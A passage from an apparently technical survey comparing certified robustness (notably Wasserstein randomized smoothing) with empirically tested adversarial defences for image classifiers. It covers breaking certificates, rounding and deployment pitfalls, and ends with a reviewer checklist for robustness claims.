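4. Random sampling finds adversarial inputs that the gradient attack missed.
5. A larger radius does not raise the success rate.

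The CIFAR-10 classifier that stayed at 43% accuracy under Hu and colleagues' attack shows the last of these signs. However, the absence of all five is only weak evidence that a defence does not mask gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defences that inject random noise into the network and warned that the list does not cover every case of masking. Smoothed classifiers also add noise, so the same caution applies to attacks on them.

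### How likely a break has to be

Those who prefer adversarial training argue that it keeps more accuracy at radii that matter. At a radius of 0.3 on MNIST, the classifier that Wu and colleagues trained is still 80.2% accurate under dual projection, while the best published median certified radius for Wasserstein smoothing is 0.0132. A certificate this small may also exclude very little, because dual projection leaves even an undefended MNIST network 63.4% accurate at a radius of 0.1, more than seven times that median. For most digits, the certificate therefore rules out only changes that no known attack could use against an undefended network. The usual reply is that a certificate is meant to provide a guarantee that doesn't depend on known attacks.

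How much the guarantee is worth depends on how likely a future break is. Let $T$ be the tested classifier's accuracy under the best known attack, $B$ its accuracy after a future attack, and $C$ the certified accuracy of the alternative. If $q$ is the chance of such an attack, the tested classifier has the higher expected accuracy when

$$q < \frac{T - C}{T - B}$$

This counts the certified classifier only at its proven minimum, which is harsh, because it may be much more accurate than its certificate shows.

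For the CIFAR-10 networks of Melis and colleagues, at an L-infinity radius of 2/255, the tested accuracy $T$ is 72.41% and the certified accuracy $C$ is 65.08%. If a future attack would reduce the tested network's accuracy to zero, the defender should prefer that network only if the chance of such an attack is below about 10%. For MNIST at a Wasserstein radius of 0.0132, $C$ is 50% and $T$ is at least 92.6%, the accuracy of Wu and colleagues' classifier at the larger radius of 0.1, so the threshold is at least 46%. Beyond a radius of about 0.037, the smoothed classifier with the best median certified radius cannot get a certificate from 10,000 votes under either formula. $C$ is then zero, and the tested classifier is the better choice unless a break is certain.

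The certificate is therefore a serious alternative to a tested defence for small L-infinity changes, where it gives up only seven points of accuracy. It gives up far more for Wasserstein changes, where its expected accuracy is higher only if a total break of the tested defence is almost as likely as not. That is not an absurd estimate for a Wasserstein-trained network that outsiders have never attacked, given what happened to the classifier of Wong and colleagues. Expected accuracy is also the wrong measure when a single undetected failure would do great harm, since a defender may then accept a lower average in return for a guaranteed minimum.

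### Attackers who ignore the bound

Both kinds of defence rely on the attacker staying within the threat model. Cullen and colleagues give this as one reason not to equate certification with security. A real attacker can rotate the image, change its colours or use a different distance measure, and needs only one method that works. Cullen and colleagues add that current certified radii are often too small to exclude changes that people would not notice.

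The objection applies equally to adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues note that training only on L-infinity attacks gives limited robustness under other distances. Purifiers have the same problem. *TARO* (2026) presents an attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes and has no norm bound, and two diffusion purifiers scored 0.0% under it. *TARO* also introduces a purifier that held up better, but the evidence comes from its designers' own tests. Attacks outside a defence's threat model show how little protection it may give in practice, though they do not refute claims made within that model.

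The mismatch is a particular problem for Wasserstein bounds. Researchers chose this distance to capture familiar image changes, but shifting a digit by a single pixel falls far outside every certified radius.

A certificate for one distance does give some cover under another. Cullen and colleagues work out the exchange rate between norms, and a similar calculation works for Wasserstein bounds. Moving an amount $m$ of mass changes one value by $-m$ and another by $+m$, an L2 change of $\sqrt{2}\,m$, and the move costs at least $m$. An L2 radius of $R$ on raw pixel values that add up to $S$ therefore covers a Wasserstein radius of

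$$\rho = \frac{R}{\sqrt{2}\,S}$$

as long as the total stays constant. For a CIFAR-10 image of average brightness, an L2 radius of 0.5 covers about 0.00024, slightly more than the best published median for flow noise, 0.00022. An ordinary L2 certificate may thus protect against moved pixel mass about as well as one designed for the purpose.

Cullen and colleagues mainly object that a certificate does not show whether an input is clean or attacked, since both kinds can be certified. This is harmless if attackers stay within the bound. Suppose the system receives an image with a certified radius of 0.01, and the attacker could have moved it by at most 0.01. The original image then lies inside the certified ball, so the classifier gives both images the same label despite the attack. That label may still be wrong, but only if the classifier would also have mislabelled the original. This guarantee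 no longer holds once the attacker exceeds the bound, so the dispute is about whether anything in the deployed system enforces the bound.

Certificates can help an attacker. A certified radius marks a region with no misclassified inputs, so an attacker can skip it and search outside. In *Et Tu Certifications* (2023), Cullen and colleagues describe an attack that uses this information. It found the smallest adversarial change 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10%. They conclude that only trusted users should see the certificates. Hiding the certificates would not stop a white-box attacker, who has the weights and can compute the same radii.

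They consider the counterargument that a partial guarantee is better than none. They answer that people who hear "guaranteed" may stop looking for other weaknesses. They would prefer to treat certificates as one part of continuous risk monitoring. Their position is largely compatible with the defence of certification in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, since they mainly criticise how people present and use the proofs and do not dispute the proofs themselves.

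### Large certificates for altered images

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, showed that an attacker can obtain a wrong label together with a large certified radius. Their Shadow Attack drops the norm bound and searches for a change that

- makes the classifier choose a particular wrong class on many noisy copies of the image, which produces a clear vote;
- varies smoothly from pixel to pixel, so that it looks like natural shading;
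- leaves the average colour almost unchanged;
- affects red, green and blue alike, so that it mostly lightens or darkens the image.

An altered image can be far from the original in L2 distance and still look natural. In one example, the smoothed classifier gave an altered ImageNet picture the wrong label with a certified radius of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for the original. The certificate is true, because every image within 0.24 of the altered picture gets the same wrong label, but the original is farther away than that.

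| Dataset | Noise level | Mean radius, natural images | Mean radius, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues say that the altered images have larger certified radii on average, but on ImageNet this is true only at the lowest noise level. They tried only ten target classes on ImageNet to save time, so a full search might have found larger radii. Even the smaller radii are large enough to look normal, so a system that trusts any input with a large certified radius would accept these images.

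The attack does not depend on Gaussian noise, so it should also work on Wasserstein smoothing. A defender can check this by running the attack without a distance limit and comparing the certified radii of the successful adversarial images with those of natural images. If the two ranges overlap, the defender cannot use the radius to tell whether an input is genuine.

### Gaps between the proof and the system

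A certificate can also mislead when the proof is correct but the calculation or the deployed system does not match it.

Smoothing needs a lower confidence bound on the vote share. If the defender puts the raw vote share into the formula instead, a unanimous vote appears to justify an unlimited radius. This mistake shows up as radii above the limit that the number of votes allows, or as a certified-accuracy curve that never reaches zero, as in the ECG experiments of Wang and colleagues. Even with a correct bound, a 0.1% chance of error per image could leave around ten wrong certificates in a test set of 10,000.

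Rounding can also break a proof, because the proof assumes exact numbers. Cullen and colleagues point to differential privacy, where closer study of deployed systems led to research on rounding errors and floating-point attacks. Wasserstein radii on CIFAR-10 are so small that the choice of number format matters. The common low-precision format bfloat16 keeps eight significant binary digits. Rounding a normalised image to bfloat16 changes its values by about 0.14% on average, which gives an L1 change of 0.0014 and a Wasserstein distance of at least 0.0007, three times the best published median radius. If the system rounds images before adding noise, two images within the certified radius of each other can end up farther apart than that radius. Rounding after the noise is harmless, because it then counts as part of the base classifier. In single precision the effect is about 65,000 times smaller.

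Deterministic verifiers need similar care. A computed margin of 0.0000001 proves nothing unless the program rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. A defender can detect most of these problems by repeating the calculation in higher precision and checking whether any certificates no longer hold.

Leaving abstentions out of the denominator overstates certified accuracy. If a smoothed classifier abstains on 200 of 1,000 images and gives 600 of the others a correct, certified label, its certified accuracy is 60%, but ignoring the abstentions would raise the figure to 75%. The shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions should add up to 100% of the test set. The same check applies to attack results, since Ghiasi and colleagues report a success rate of 98.5% for one version of their attack, but only among images on which the classifier did not abstain.

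The deployed model may also differ from the certified one. A certificate for a smoothed classifier does not apply to its base classifier, but an operator who finds 10,000 votes per prediction too slow may run the network only once. The response time usually reveals this shortcut. Compressing or retraining the network also invalidates the old certificates, even if accuracy stays the same.

Changes to preprocessing are harder to spot. If the system enlarges each 28 × 28 image to 56 × 56 before smoothing, moving mass by one original pixel means moving it by two new ones, so a certified radius of 0.02 on the enlarged image is only 0.01 on the original. Tested defences have the same weakness, and Tramèr and colleagues advise attackers to include every preprocessing step in the attack where they can.

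Cullen and colleagues describe most certification code as far from ready for deployment. They recommend the approach of OpenDP, an open-source differential privacy project whose contributors check both the code and the proofs. The mathematics also needs independent checking. The time-warping certificate in *Fortifying Time Series* has an error that was found without a new attack and can be shown with a seven-step signal.

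### Questions for a claim of certified Wasserstein robustness

A reviewer can put the following questions to anyone who claims certified robustness against Wasserstein-bounded attacks on images or time series.

| Question | Answer that should satisfy |
|---|---|
| What does the radius measure? | The movement of mass within a single input, with the order, ground cost, normalisation and treatment of channels stated. A radius around the whole data distribution does not qualify. |
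| What could an attacker do at this radius? | A concrete description, such as "move 1% of the brightness by one pixel", and evidence that the attacks the defender expects fit within it. |
| Can the attacker change the total, or use negative values? | The deployed system normalises every input in the same way as the proof, or the proof covers such changes. For signals with negative values, the claim gives the conversion and any added constant. |
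| Has anyone checked the proof independently? | Yes, including on small examples where a reviewer can compute the true radius by hand or with an exact solver. |
| What share of all test inputs is both correct and certified? | A curve over several radii, with wrong answers and abstentions counted as failures, next to the clean accuracy of the same classifier. |
| How did the defender bound the vote? | With fresh noisy copies, a stated error rate and a lower confidence bound. No reported radius exceeds the limit for that number of votes. Deterministic methods do not need this step. |
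| Could rounding change the result? | The system adds noise before any low-precision step, or the verifier rounds its bounds outwards. Higher precision gives the same certificates. |
| Is the certified system the one in use? | The defender certified the complete deployed system, with the same weights, preprocessing and voting rule, and repeats the process after every change. |
| Does it beat a converted norm certificate? | Yes, at the same clean accuracy. An L1 radius $R$ converts to $R/(2S)$ and an L2 radius to $R/(\sqrt{2}\,S)$, where $S$ is the sum of the input's raw values. |
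| How does the same classifier do under attack? | Testers ran dual projection or Frank-Wolfe, using gradients averaged over noisy copies if the classifier is smoothed. Attacked accuracy is at least as high as certified accuracy at every radius, apart from the stated error rate. |
| What would adversarial training achieve at this radius? | A comparison with a classifier trained on a strong Wasserstein attack and then attacked by someone other than its designers. |
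| What happens if an attacker exceeds the radius? | The defender does not treat a large certificate as proof that an input is genuine, and has other controls for such inputs. |
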